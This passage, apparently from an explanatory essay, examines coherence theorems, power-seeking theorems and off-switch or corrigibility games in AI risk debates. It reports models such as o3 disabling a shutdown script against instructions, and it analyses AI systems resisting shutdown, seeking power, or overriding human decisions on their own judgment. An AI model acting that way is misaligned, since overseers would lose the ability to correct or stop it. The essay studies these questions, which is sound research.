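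Organisations also succeed without this immunity. In Bales's example, Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent, yet the board's preferences form a cycle. Real companies in fiercely competitive markets vote this way, and money pumps don't seem to be what ruins them.

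Bales and Thornley disagree about which axiom money-pump arguments fail to support. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works when the aim is only to model behaviour, but finds that the argument for continuity fails. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% chance or any smaller chance. That looks strange, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, so a money pump can't show that agents must satisfy continuity.

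Bales still thinks that development will probably push AI systems towards approximating expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations they meet often. To predict their behaviour from this, we would also need to know roughly what their preferences are. Bales suggests that this knowledge may then be more useful than the theorem.

### Homework problems

Yudkowsky had already explained why arguments like these would not be persuasive in a written debate on Discord in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Ngo thought that AI systems might become superhuman at science well before they were inclined to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that any capable mind works by planning towards outcomes, and that people who didn't see this were like inventors of perpetual-motion machines who, when shown the flaw in one design, come back with a more complicated one.

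Yudkowsky said people might need to do exercises to see the general principle, as physics students do, and that some would need more than others. In the second conversation, he and Ngo discussed an example in which a student would look at an agent whose choices supposedly couldn't fit expected utility, work out how to pump money from it, and do this a few dozen times. But Yudkowsky also admitted that he didn't know which exercises to set.

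There is a good case for taking this kind of expertise seriously. A physicist can correctly reject a perpetual-motion machine without finding the broken part. Strong chess players often see that a position is lost before they can say why. People who have worked on a problem for twenty years notice patterns that newcomers miss, and they would have to leave out much of what they know if they could speak only when every step was explicit. Yudkowsky could also point to a record of sorts. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected AI to need less specialised machinery than Hanson did, and GPT-3 turned out to be more general than even Yudkowsky had argued, as Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed.

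The physicist, though, can offer a doubter evidence. Anyone can measure the efficiency of an engine, and engineers have failed for two centuries to beat the theoretical limit. Ngo wanted similar evidence for expected utility theory. In the second conversation, he and Yudkowsky repeatedly returned to whether the theory had made any successful new predictions. Ngo argued that deep theories usually do, and that people easily overrate a theory that fits what they already know.

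Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions look obvious because people had already made them in shallower forms, such as that people want some things more than others and act on what they think is likely. He cited the Apollo programme as stronger evidence than anything in economics, since evolution had shaped humans for life on the savannah and they still went to the Moon. He also predicted that a large neural network trained until it solves many new problems will tend to weigh outcomes by value and likelihood, and roughly multiply the two to divide resources between competing plans. He and Ngo both recognised that nobody could yet check this. Yudkowsky claimed less certainty than a physicist would have about thermodynamics, but thought people had to reason from the only two examples of general optimisation they could study, evolution and humans.

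Wentworth later offered a prediction that was closer to what Ngo had asked for and would properly test the theory, though on bacteria rather than AI. Bacteria can often turn one chemical into another and back again, which uses energy. If they use resources efficiently, they should shut down one of the two routes rather than waste energy running both. If a biologist found both routes running, Wentworth would expect the waste to serve some unnoticed purpose, and would count it heavily against the theory if it didn't.

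The burden of the disagreement fell mostly on Ngo, who offered to stop arguing and simply learn. Later that day Yudkowsky set one exercise, which was to imagine a planner that considers only hypothetical problems, feed it real ones, and meditate until you see how close it always was to being dangerous. The exercise specifies in advance what the person doing it should conclude. A critic who does it and still disagrees can't tell whether they have failed to grasp the principle or the principle is false, and an expert can always prescribe more exercises. Thornley's post is a problem for this defence because it amounts to a completed exercise. Yudkowsky had suggested taking an agent that violates expected utility theory and finding the money pump, and Thornley took such an agent and found a rule that stops the pump from working.

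In 2024 a newcomer to LessWrong asked whether anyone had published the homework problems. The newcomer had looked hard for a written refutation of Thornley, which Habryka had expected somebody to produce, and had found none. Thornley's post had 123 upvotes and 116 comments by then. One person replied that they didn't see this as a weak point in the case for doom, since intelligent systems that modify themselves would become goal-directed anyway. The newcomer found this baffling, because the money pumps had been the stated reason for believing it.

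In a more careful answer, Wentworth thought Thornley's arguments were not quite right in some ways, but agreed that none of the classic theorems proves that a powerful agent is a utility maximiser. The theorems assume other properties, which a powerful agent may or may not have. To prove that powerful agents are utility maximisers, someone would first have to define a powerful agent mathematically.

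Wentworth also sketched a proof that an agent acts as if it assigned probabilities to possible worlds, provided that no alternative would do better across all of them. Another reader replied with a counterexample. You can pass, or stake $1 on whether a coin lands heads or tails, and a correct call pays $3. Passing meets Wentworth's condition, because either bet loses a dollar if the call is wrong. But passing never maximises expected value, because whatever the chance of heads, one of the bets gains at least 50 cents on average. The proof needs a further assumption, for instance that you may toss a coin of your own to decide which bet to make. Doing so gains 50 cents on average however the first coin lands, so it beats passing. Wentworth said the unwritten part of the argument covered this. The reader also proved a version for agents that are only nearly optimal, which Wentworth had said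 nobody had done.

The newcomer's search doesn't prove that Thornley is right, since people may be too busy to correct a mistake. Wentworth had also made his concession before Thornley's post. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, he listed several problems with the known coherence theorems and said that the "real" one had yet to be discovered.

### What language models prefer

Researchers can now test part of the claim. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) asked language models which they preferred in pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, then fitted utilities to the answers. Larger models answered more consistently, and in the largest the chance of finding a preference cycle was below 1%. Larger models also rated gambles closer to the probability-weighted average of their possible results, which is roughly what Yudkowsky had predicted four years earlier.

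This is evidence for the pressure that Grace described, at least in what models say. It is weaker evidence for completeness, because the models had to pick one of two options. A model with a preferential gap would also have picked one, and its answers could look like indifference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' stated preferences changed with small differences in how the question was asked. It also repeated one of the best-known comparisons, about the value of lives in different countries, and found that GPT-4o usually gave a neutral answer when it could.

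*The Hot Mess of AI*, a January 2026 study by Hägele and colleagues, points in a different direction. It divided models' errors into a consistent part, where a model goes wrong in the same way every time, and a random part. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the random part became. Bigger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more consistent than small ones, and sometimes less. This kind of consistency differs from coherence in the economist's sense, since an agent can have perfectly transitive preferences and still make random mistakes in acting on them. Still, the results make it harder to assume that a more capable system will pursue one goal steadily through a long task. Developers have since released much more capable models than any in these studies, so the trends matter more than the scores.

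### What would settle it

The episode supports the view that models open arguments to challenge, though the process was slow. The complete class theorem's assumptions are written at the top, and the gap was plain once someone read them with this question in mind. Strangers found a flaw in Thornley's rule and a missing assumption in Wentworth's proof, and explained each in a paragraph. A remark about "deep patterns" would probably be hard to correct so exactly.

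People cited the theorems for about fifteen years, even though the assumptions were in print the whole time. The word "theorem" made a prediction about machines sound mathematically settled, so readers had little reason to look for a premise about completeness. Romer and Pfleiderer would recognise this problem. When Thornley found the premise, some defenders fell back on the intuition that capable minds are goal-directed, which may be true but has not been proved.

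Thornley wrote the post while on a philosophy fellowship at an AI safety organisation, and two of the best-known people in the field replied immediately. The newcomer, who had no such standing, also got a careful answer. In this case the mathematics was less of a barrier than the exercises Yudkowsky set, because anyone could look up an axiom, but he had only sketched a couple of the exercises.

The remaining disagreement is about how strongly training pushes AI systems towards complete preferences, and experiments could measure that. Researchers could offer a model two options it seems unable to rank, then add a small bonus to one and see whether its choices shift. If they don't, that suggests a gap in the model's preferences. The tests should use decisions with real consequences inside a task instead of survey questions, and researchers could repeat them as the model becomes more capable.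 If the gaps close without anyone trying to close them, that would support Yudkowsky's prediction. Thornley has proposed creating such gaps on purpose, to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. If those gaps last through further training, the coherence argument would be much weaker.

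## Do theorems show that AI systems will seek power?

Acting as if they were maximising expected utility would not by itself make capable AI systems dangerous. The worry comes from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, but Bostrom did not measure the range of goals to which it applies. To turn the thesis into a theorem, Turner and colleagues had to define both power and "most goals", and critics have disputed both definitions.

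### Power as a number

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve many different goals. In a Markov decision process a goal is a reward function. For a state *s* and a reward function *R*, *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent starting in *s* can collect, with later rewards discounted at the rate γ. The power of the state is

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where E is the average over whatever collection of reward functions the modeller is considering. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change what it gets there. The fraction in front turns a total, which would grow without limit as γ approached 1, into an average per step.

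Suppose a robot stands at a junction. One door leads to Off, where it stays forever. The other leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the robot stays forever in whichever room it picks. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. Off's reward averages 0.5, so with γ at 0.9 its total value averages 5. Subtracting the first 0.5 leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives Off a power of 0.5. From the corridor, the robot can choose the room with the highest reward. The highest of three such rewards averages 0.75, so the corridor's power is 0.75.

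Power in this sense isn't power over anybody, since the robot may be alone in its universe. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when or why an agent seeking this kind of power would disempower others.

### Counting goals

The robot has more power in the corridor, but it will still go to Off if its reward function favours Off. Turner and colleagues therefore count how many reward functions favour each choice.

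There are 24 ways to assign the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 to Off and the three rooms, one to each. If the robot's choice depends only on where it ends up, it goes wherever the 4 is. Off gets the 4 in six of the assignments and a room gets it in the other 18, so the robot avoids shutdown in three quarters of them.

The proof works by swapping numbers. If an assignment sends the robot to Off, exchanging Off's number with room A's sends it to room A instead. Exchanging with room B or room C works the same way, so each assignment that favours Off produces three that favour a room. This holds for any four numbers as long as one is the largest, so the theorem doesn't depend on rewards being random. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set of end states as favour the smaller one.

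Off is outnumbered because it is only one option, and room A alone would be outnumbered just as badly. But shutdown, unlike most real places, has no exit. If the robot could leave room A, it might well visit without staying. It can't leave Off, so a robot that tends not to end up in Off has to avoid it altogether.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules of movement but ignoring its score. If a ghost is to the left, going left leads to a single game-over screen, while the other directions leave thousands of outcomes possible. Most ways of assigning rewards to screens therefore favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

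The title *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* is broader than the paper's theorems. An appendix includes a case where one route has a power of 3/4 and another has 2/3, yet the route with more power is the best choice for only a third of reward functions. For the rest, it is a detour. Turner and colleagues wrote that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

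### From staying on to taking over

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Arguments for catastrophe such as Carlsmith's depend on the third. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if it were safe, because of other values such as fairness and other people's welfare.

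Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown would be a good answer to someone who says that we could simply switch off an AI that was trying to take over, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would try. To support that further claim, they conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad calls this premise shifting, and points out that an agent putting itself in the best position to save the whales also seeks power in the theorem's sense. The charge is fair, although an AI that resisted shutdown to save the whales would still be a serious problem for the people running it.

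Thorstad also reversed the count by replacing Off with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the other door still leads to three rooms, the largest of the twelve rewards falls in Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve, so three quarters of the assignments now favour going there.

Anyone who trusts the counting method has to accept that engineers could make an AI safe by giving it a Dreamland. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to the natural reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all nine states are much the same and value them alike. But if the number of states in Dreamland is such weak evidence of what the agent will do, the fact that Off is only one state is weak evidence too.

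The rearrangements are a bigger problem. In another of Thorstad's examples, an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms, and it values the eight possible states at (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1). The 3 is for shutdown, the 2s are for places in the left room, the 1s are for places in the right room, and the 0s are for the starting point and the two entrances. This agent shuts itself down, but if the 3 and the last 1 are swapped, it goes to the right room instead. If only the long run matters, about 72% of the rearrangements make somewhere else better than shutdown, about 19% make shutdown best, and the rest are ties.

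However, the agent acts on the values it has, and those lead it to shut down. The 72% would help us predict what trained systems do only if training could easily have produced any of the rearrangements. Thorstad compares this to meeting an old lady whom you could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder. Most people value helping her far above the other three. Three quarters of the ways to rearrange those four values would make a crime the best choice, but nobody thinks most people came close to having such values. Adding more crimes would raise the fraction without making anyone more dangerous.

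Turner and colleagues had anticipated this. In a footnote they accept that people may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others, and they later add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They suspect it might still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but counting rearrangements can't support that claim, because it is about designers and training.

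Thorstad's own optimism about training also has little support. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons, but a model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a far more capable one would do.

### Few assumptions, few conclusions

According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has shown that if we assume almost nothing about the people who design an AI, we can conclude only that the AI will tend to favour keeping its options open, keeping its current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Seeking power over humans isn't one of these tendencies, and Gallow argues that disempowering people might even reduce the AI's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. This is only partly reassuring, since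 an agent that wants to keep its current goals has a reason to resist correction.

The older model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares has a similar weakness. In their main example, each region of the universe is a collection of bits, and the agent scrambles bits in regions it cares less about to get energy for regions it cares more about. They suppose that humans live in one region and conclude that the agent won't leave it alone. But somebody has to choose the number that represents how much the agent cares about each region. Thorstad notes that human designers would presumably give the human region a large number, in which case the same theorem implies that the agent will move resources towards people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reasonably expected trouble even then, though they did not prove it. They argued that human preferences are complicated and that the agent would arrange the region to suit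 its own.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* supports part of the thesis. In its model, the agent's utilities are random, with no outcome favoured over another, and power is a convergent goal on several definitions. The paper also proves that no convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face, which limits what anyone can predict from the first result. If one door leads to rooms A and B and another to rooms C and D, neither offers more power, and we can't guess which door the agent will choose without knowing what it wants. A door to all four rooms is at least as good as either, whatever the agent wants. The results are therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a chance at near-total power. People worry about these agents most, but nobody can observe them yet.

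### Agents that learn

Optimal policies are rare outside toy problems. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found that the swapping argument works without them, as long as the agent is retargetable. This means roughly that changing the agent's rewards, or whatever else sets its aims, can change its choices.

Suppose the robot at the junction goes to the destination with the largest number 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four destinations at random. It goes to Off 77.5% of the time if Off has the largest number and 7.5% of the time if a room has it, so it is still more likely than not to avoid Off under 18 of the 24 assignments. The count would be the same for a robot that always goes to the destination with the smallest number. A robot whose stop button cuts the power to its motor is not retargetable in this way, because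 pressing the button stops it whatever its rewards are.

This is an improvement because the theorem no longer requires an impossibly good agent. But it still relies on counting rearrangements, so Thorstad's objection about the old lady applies here too.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to answer that objection by including training in the model. They consider every goal consistent with an agent's behavior in training. In one of their examples, the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent could have learned either to get the coin or to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

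Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. The agent never met any of these states in training, so exchanging their rewards produces goals that fit its training record equally well. If the agent cares enough about the future, and there are *n* states that it can reach and keep returning to, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of these goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, the minimum is again three quarters.

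Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and ask other researchers to investigate how likely they are to hold. The most doubtful is that training an agent picks at random one of the goals consistent with its training. Such an agent would learn nothing in familiar situations about what to value in new ones. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, had learned a simple rule and followed it to the wrong place, which is a different kind of failure and easier to predict. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that shutdown is new to the agent, so their theorem doesn't cover a system that has learned to recognise and accept shutdown.

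### Twenty definitions

The most persistent critic of the mathematics was Ofer Givoli, who argued with Alexander Turner, the paper's lead author, through several versions of it. Givoli complained that readers had to absorb about 20 definitions to find out which environments the theorems covered. He thought very few people had done this, even though people in AI safety had given the work a lot of praise.

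Givoli also produced counterexamples. In one, a car is on a one-way street with five positions. It can stay or move forward, and the last position is shutdown. The first position has the most power, because the car can still reach all the others. But if we assign a different reward to each position, the first position gets the largest reward in only a fifth of the possible assignments. In the other four fifths, the car moves forward at once and gives up some of its power.

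Turner replied that the example supported the theorem, since most assignments also keep the car from ending up in shutdown. Both were right. Turner then explained in a couple of sentences that seeking power and acting optimally go together when two actions lead to separate sets of end states and one set contains a copy of the other. On Givoli's street the sets overlap, because a car that waits can still go everywhere that a car that moves can. Turner agreed that the paper should have explained this, and it now describes a fork in the road where the two sets are separate.

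Random events can also be a problem for the proof. If even one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random, no strategy can guarantee a particular final screen, and Givoli argued that the sets of outcomes then can't match in the way the proof requires. Turner and colleagues mention that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to satisfy, but a reader who remembers only the Pac-Man example wouldn't know how easily the condition fails.

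Givoli also raised a more fundamental objection, that the result depends on how the model defines its states. Suppose we add to every state a log of everything the agent has done so far. Nothing else in the world changes, but no two histories lead to the same state any more. If the agent always has the same number of actions to choose from, every state now has equally many futures and therefore equal power. Turner accepted that most goals defined on these longer descriptions wouldn't favour any particular behaviour, but answered that the goals people give to AI systems don't depend on such logs. That is sensible, but it requires an assumption about which goals are realistic, and the theorem was supposed to work without one. Dreamland exploits the same weakness by changing how many states the model contains.

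Turner thought the paper was already hedged more carefully than most, and that hedging can go too far. When Givoli raised the complaint on another forum, an onlooker who admitted to not understanding the math wondered whether Givoli might have an agenda or be "just a gadfly". The onlooker added that the same doubts could apply to their own account, and that Givoli's tone seemed fine.

### The spherical cow

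Richard Ngo challenged Turner without using any of these definitions. He argued that optimal policies are the wrong thing to think about. A human whose neurons were arranged in the best possible way for having descendants would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but we can't infer from this how actual people behave. Ngo also knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but could still say with confidence that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, wasn't going to take over the world.

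Turner compared this objection to complaining that real cows aren't spheres when a physicist works out how a spherical cow would roll downhill. Turner thought it better to start with the spherical cow and then ask which differences matter than to forbid anyone to think about it. Ngo replied that some simplifications change what is being studied. Finding the optimal policy in anything like the real world would take infinite computing power, so in his version the cow has infinite weight, and the model predicts that it will swallow the bottom of the hill.

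Turner's better argument was roughly that I can't predict how Garry Kasparov will open a game of chess, but I can predict that he won't let me checkmate him in two moves. Similarly, for most reward functions, even we can think of a better plan than shutting down, so a capable agent should find one too. The agent doesn't have to be optimal for this argument to work, but the argument does assume that the agent pursues the reward, and this was Ngo's other doubt. The goals that a system learns in training may be very different from the reward functions a mathematician would list. For example, training might be good at producing systems that follow rules and bad at producing systems that pursue outcomes.

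Turner disagreed, and Ngo mostly dropped out of the discussion to write up his arguments more generally. Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that not listening had been "a serious error" which made the work much less impactful. Turner had come to believe that reward shapes a system's behaviour during training without necessarily becoming its goal. The post that first explained the theorems to a wide audience now opens with a warning about that mistake.

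In the same note, Turner says the theorems are still interesting when applied to the values a system uses in its own planning, instead of to the reward that trained it. Turner also thinks the paper with Tadepalli might apply to realistic agents, but was reluctant to share it for fear of encouraging people to worry about utility maximisers in the wrong way.

### Switching off real models

By 2025 researchers could test this question on working systems. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled the shutdown script so they could finish, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. But researchers at Google DeepMind found that this resistance disappeared in their tests when the instructions clearly stated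 that allowing shutdown mattered more than completing the task.

These results neither confirm the theorems nor vindicate their critics. The count of reward functions gives no reason to expect that one clear sentence would change the outcome, and a model that has learned to finish its tasks may bypass an interruption without caring about its future options. But these systems had careful designers and were trained on a great deal of moral philosophy, and some of them still resisted interruption. The tests have largely replaced the theorems as evidence about models in use. A theorem could still be useful for systems too capable to test safely, but someone would first have to show that its assumptions about learned goals are roughly true.

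### Who changed whose mind

Krugman and Rodrik could point to several benefits of having a model. Givoli's street and Thorstad's Dreamland each show, in a few lines, exactly where the counting argument stops working. Turner and Tadepalli identified the assumption that the original proof needed, which was not optimality. It is hard to imagine anyone testing Bostrom's phrase "wide range of final goals" this precisely.

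The episode gives more support to the view that models hide the premises that matter. The paper has only one sentence on the premise that optimal policies can stand in for highly intelligent agents, but many pages on the symmetries. Turner and Givoli argued at great length about the symmetries, yet the objection that eventually changed Turner's mind was about that one sentence and contained no mathematics. Romer might also see mathiness in the gap between the title and the theorems, though Turner and colleagues did put their caveats in print.

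The proofs also affected who paid attention to the idea. One person told Turner that they had often sent researchers at DeepMind to the paper, because a formal paper from a leading conference was a much better reference for that audience than Omohundro's essay. The mathematics led people to consider an idea they might have dismissed in prose. Critics didn't get the same benefit. Givoli learned the definitions, but a stranger still speculated about motives. Ngo, already well known in the field, got long and serious replies to an objection that Turner accepted only later.

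## Would an AI unsure of its goal accept being switched off?

The agents in Turner and colleagues' theorems are certain of their goals. Stuart Russell thinks engineers should stop building machines like that. He proposes an AI that tries to satisfy people's preferences without being sure what they are. If someone reached for its off switch, the AI would take this as evidence that it was about to do something they didn't want, and would let them press it.

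Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied that this deference wouldn't last. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out their objection. An AI that learns from people becomes more certain of its goal, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can predict this, it also has a reason to stop people from switching it off before then.

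### The game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, turned his idea into a game between a person and a robot. The robot can take a particular action at once, propose it and wait while the person decides whether to switch the robot off, or switch itself off. Its goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain how good the action is.

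Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the bad action.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.

The robot therefore waits for the person to decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the robot's other moves, whatever the robot believes. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

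People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. At *e* = 0.4, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and above 0.4 the robot does better by ignoring the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

With these stakes, a robot that is inclined to act defers to a person only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good will override someone who errs 2% of the time. If the robot is certain, it gains nothing by waiting for the person's decision, even if the person never errs. Engineers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be too bad at choosing which actions to propose.

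### A fourth move

MIRI's objection amounts to giving the robot another move, which is to disable the switch, find out what people want, and then act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already mentioned this possibility. In their conclusion, they list as an important limitation that the robot can learn about its objective only from the person's decision.

The new move is easy to add to the example. If investigating uses no resources and the robot reaches the wrong answer with probability *d*, investigating is worth 6 − 10*d*. The robot prefers investigating to waiting whenever it expects to make fewer mistakes than the person would.

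The danger is that a robot that believes it serves people better than they serve themselves may be wrong about what serving them means. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes an AI that is sure people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour, and unsure only about the colour. Once it asks and learns that the answer is red, it has no more questions.

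One possible fix is to limit how much the AI learns, but the Arbital article explains why this is difficult. The AI has a reason to defer to people only if their behaviour shows what they want, and in that case it can learn from their behaviour and stop deferring.

Alexander's post also includes an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell put MIRI's example back into the original game by treating "do nothing, keep observing" as the robot's proposed action. He argued that the robot should ask first if observing might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks. Nobody needs to object if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. Russell added that the paperclip AI could exist only if its prior (its beliefs before seeing any evidence) gave zero probability to everything people really want.

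Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thought that any learning rule anyone knows how to write would by then have settled on values far from human ones. Alexander did not pick a winner but said the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. If it could, Yudkowsky's argument works; otherwise, Russell's does.

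Russell and Yudkowsky agree about what happens in the game, since both accept that an AI with a fixed goal won't want people to switch it off. They disagree about how likely engineers are to give an AI a prior it can't recover from, and the prior is one of the game's assumptions.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Five years before that exchange, Carey built a version of the crux into a similar game in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an AI works out people's goals from their behaviour and tries to advance them. MIRI funded Carey's research.

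In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 to one type of person and −50 to another, and the AI is equally likely to meet either. One time in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, and the AI counts the −50 as +54. The faulty AI then prefers the risky action for both types of person, so nothing the person says, including an order to shut down, can change its choice.

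A faulty AI meets the second type of person 5% of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% of cases bring at most 2 each, adding at most 1.9 to the average, so people would do better never to turn the AI on. If engineers hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys. That brings 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9.

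Carey wrote that a wrong prior would cause the same problem after a trivial change to the example. He argued for a shutdown module small and simple enough for engineers to verify, which would work even if the rest of the program were full of mistakes. But he also showed that a faulty AI will bypass the button if it can find a way to, so the module must be paired with an AI that has no reason to avoid it. MIRI's post announcing the work, *New paper*, describes it as using the CIRL framework to formalise the problem, so MIRI was now making its case in Russell's terms.

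Russell was also a co-author of a later paper that found trouble even when the AI has no bugs and the person makes no mistakes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. In their main example, someone wants to delete some files and an AI has code that might do it. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, the AI knows which type of code it has, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

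| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should say no on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and yes on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff over all four cases is then 1. The AI does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The person then knows that the code is modern whenever the AI asks.

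If the AI could also say which type of code it had, asking every time would score 2, the best possible result. But Garber and colleagues proved that a limited increase in what the AI can say sometimes makes it ask less often. Giving the person more information can have the same effect. By the game's scoring, the person is better off when the AI doesn't ask, but Garber and colleagues point out that the score may leave out things people care about.

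In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth looks at how confident the AI is. Neth starts from Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because there is a 60% chance she says yes, and a booking she approves is worth 30 on average.

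Neth then makes Rob more confident, with values from −10 to 90. Booking at once is now worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5. But Alice's answer might mislead Rob because she mumbles, lies or deceives herself about what she wants. If this happens with probability *ε*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*ε*, and Rob should book without asking once *ε* passes about 1.2%. Rob could also hear her answer and ignore it, so an AI that values information doesn't necessarily defer.

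Russell's proposal was attractive because nobody would have to write down the right goals in advance. Neth argues that engineers would instead have to write down the right prior, which is presumably just as hard. This is close to Yudkowsky's worry, but readers can check Neth's version by doing the arithmetic.

The argument also assumes that asking has no downside. In Neth's second example, Rob won't ask if interrupting Alice lowers her payoff by more than 0.5. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines this assumption along with two others, that the person is rational and that the game lasts only one round. In a longer game, a robot that lets someone switch it off loses the chance to learn and help later. Freedman and Gleave remark that "where there's a proof there's also an assumption", which fairly summarizes how people have used this model.

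### Giving up complete preferences

Elliott Thornley, who had argued that coherence theorems don't show what people cite them to show, also used decision theory to study the off switch. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems about why this is hard.

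In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) restates the first theorem in plain terms. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 0, and there is a 50% chance of a press if it does nothing. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5. Cutting the chance to 10% is worth 9, so the agent interferes. If shutting down were worth 12, it would try to get someone to press the button. *The Shutdown Problem* adds that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button.

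An agent that values the two outcomes exactly equally has no reason to interfere, but a small bonus for either one gives it a reason. Carey had run into the same difficulty when he tried giving the AI as much reward for shutting down as it expected to get by carrying on. He found that it would still avoid the button for a trivial additional reward.

Thornley avoids the problem by dropping the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. His agent can rank two ways of spending ten hours, but has no preference between running for one hour and running for ten, even if one of them comes with a small bonus. It also rejects choices that leave it worse off however long it runs. Such an agent won't spend resources to block the button, because doing so would leave it worse off whether it runs for one hour or ten.

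Thorstad questions whether the theorem describes agents we should expect. One of its six assumptions is that the agent cares only about the outcome of its choice, not about whether it tampered with the button to bring that outcome about. Thorstad's dog wants to eat something disgusting off the pavement, but drops it when asked. An AI might likewise prefer to keep going but also prefer to stop when told to. Thorstad also argues that technical fixes for the shutdown problem make AI systems perform much worse, so we should know how likely dangerous resistance is before adopting them.

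Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* offers another fix, which ranks deference above the task so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. Nayebi proves guarantees for games with many rounds and hidden information, two of the complications that earlier critics raised. Engineers would still have to build an AI whose objectives are ranked that way.

### Why the arguments were easier to follow

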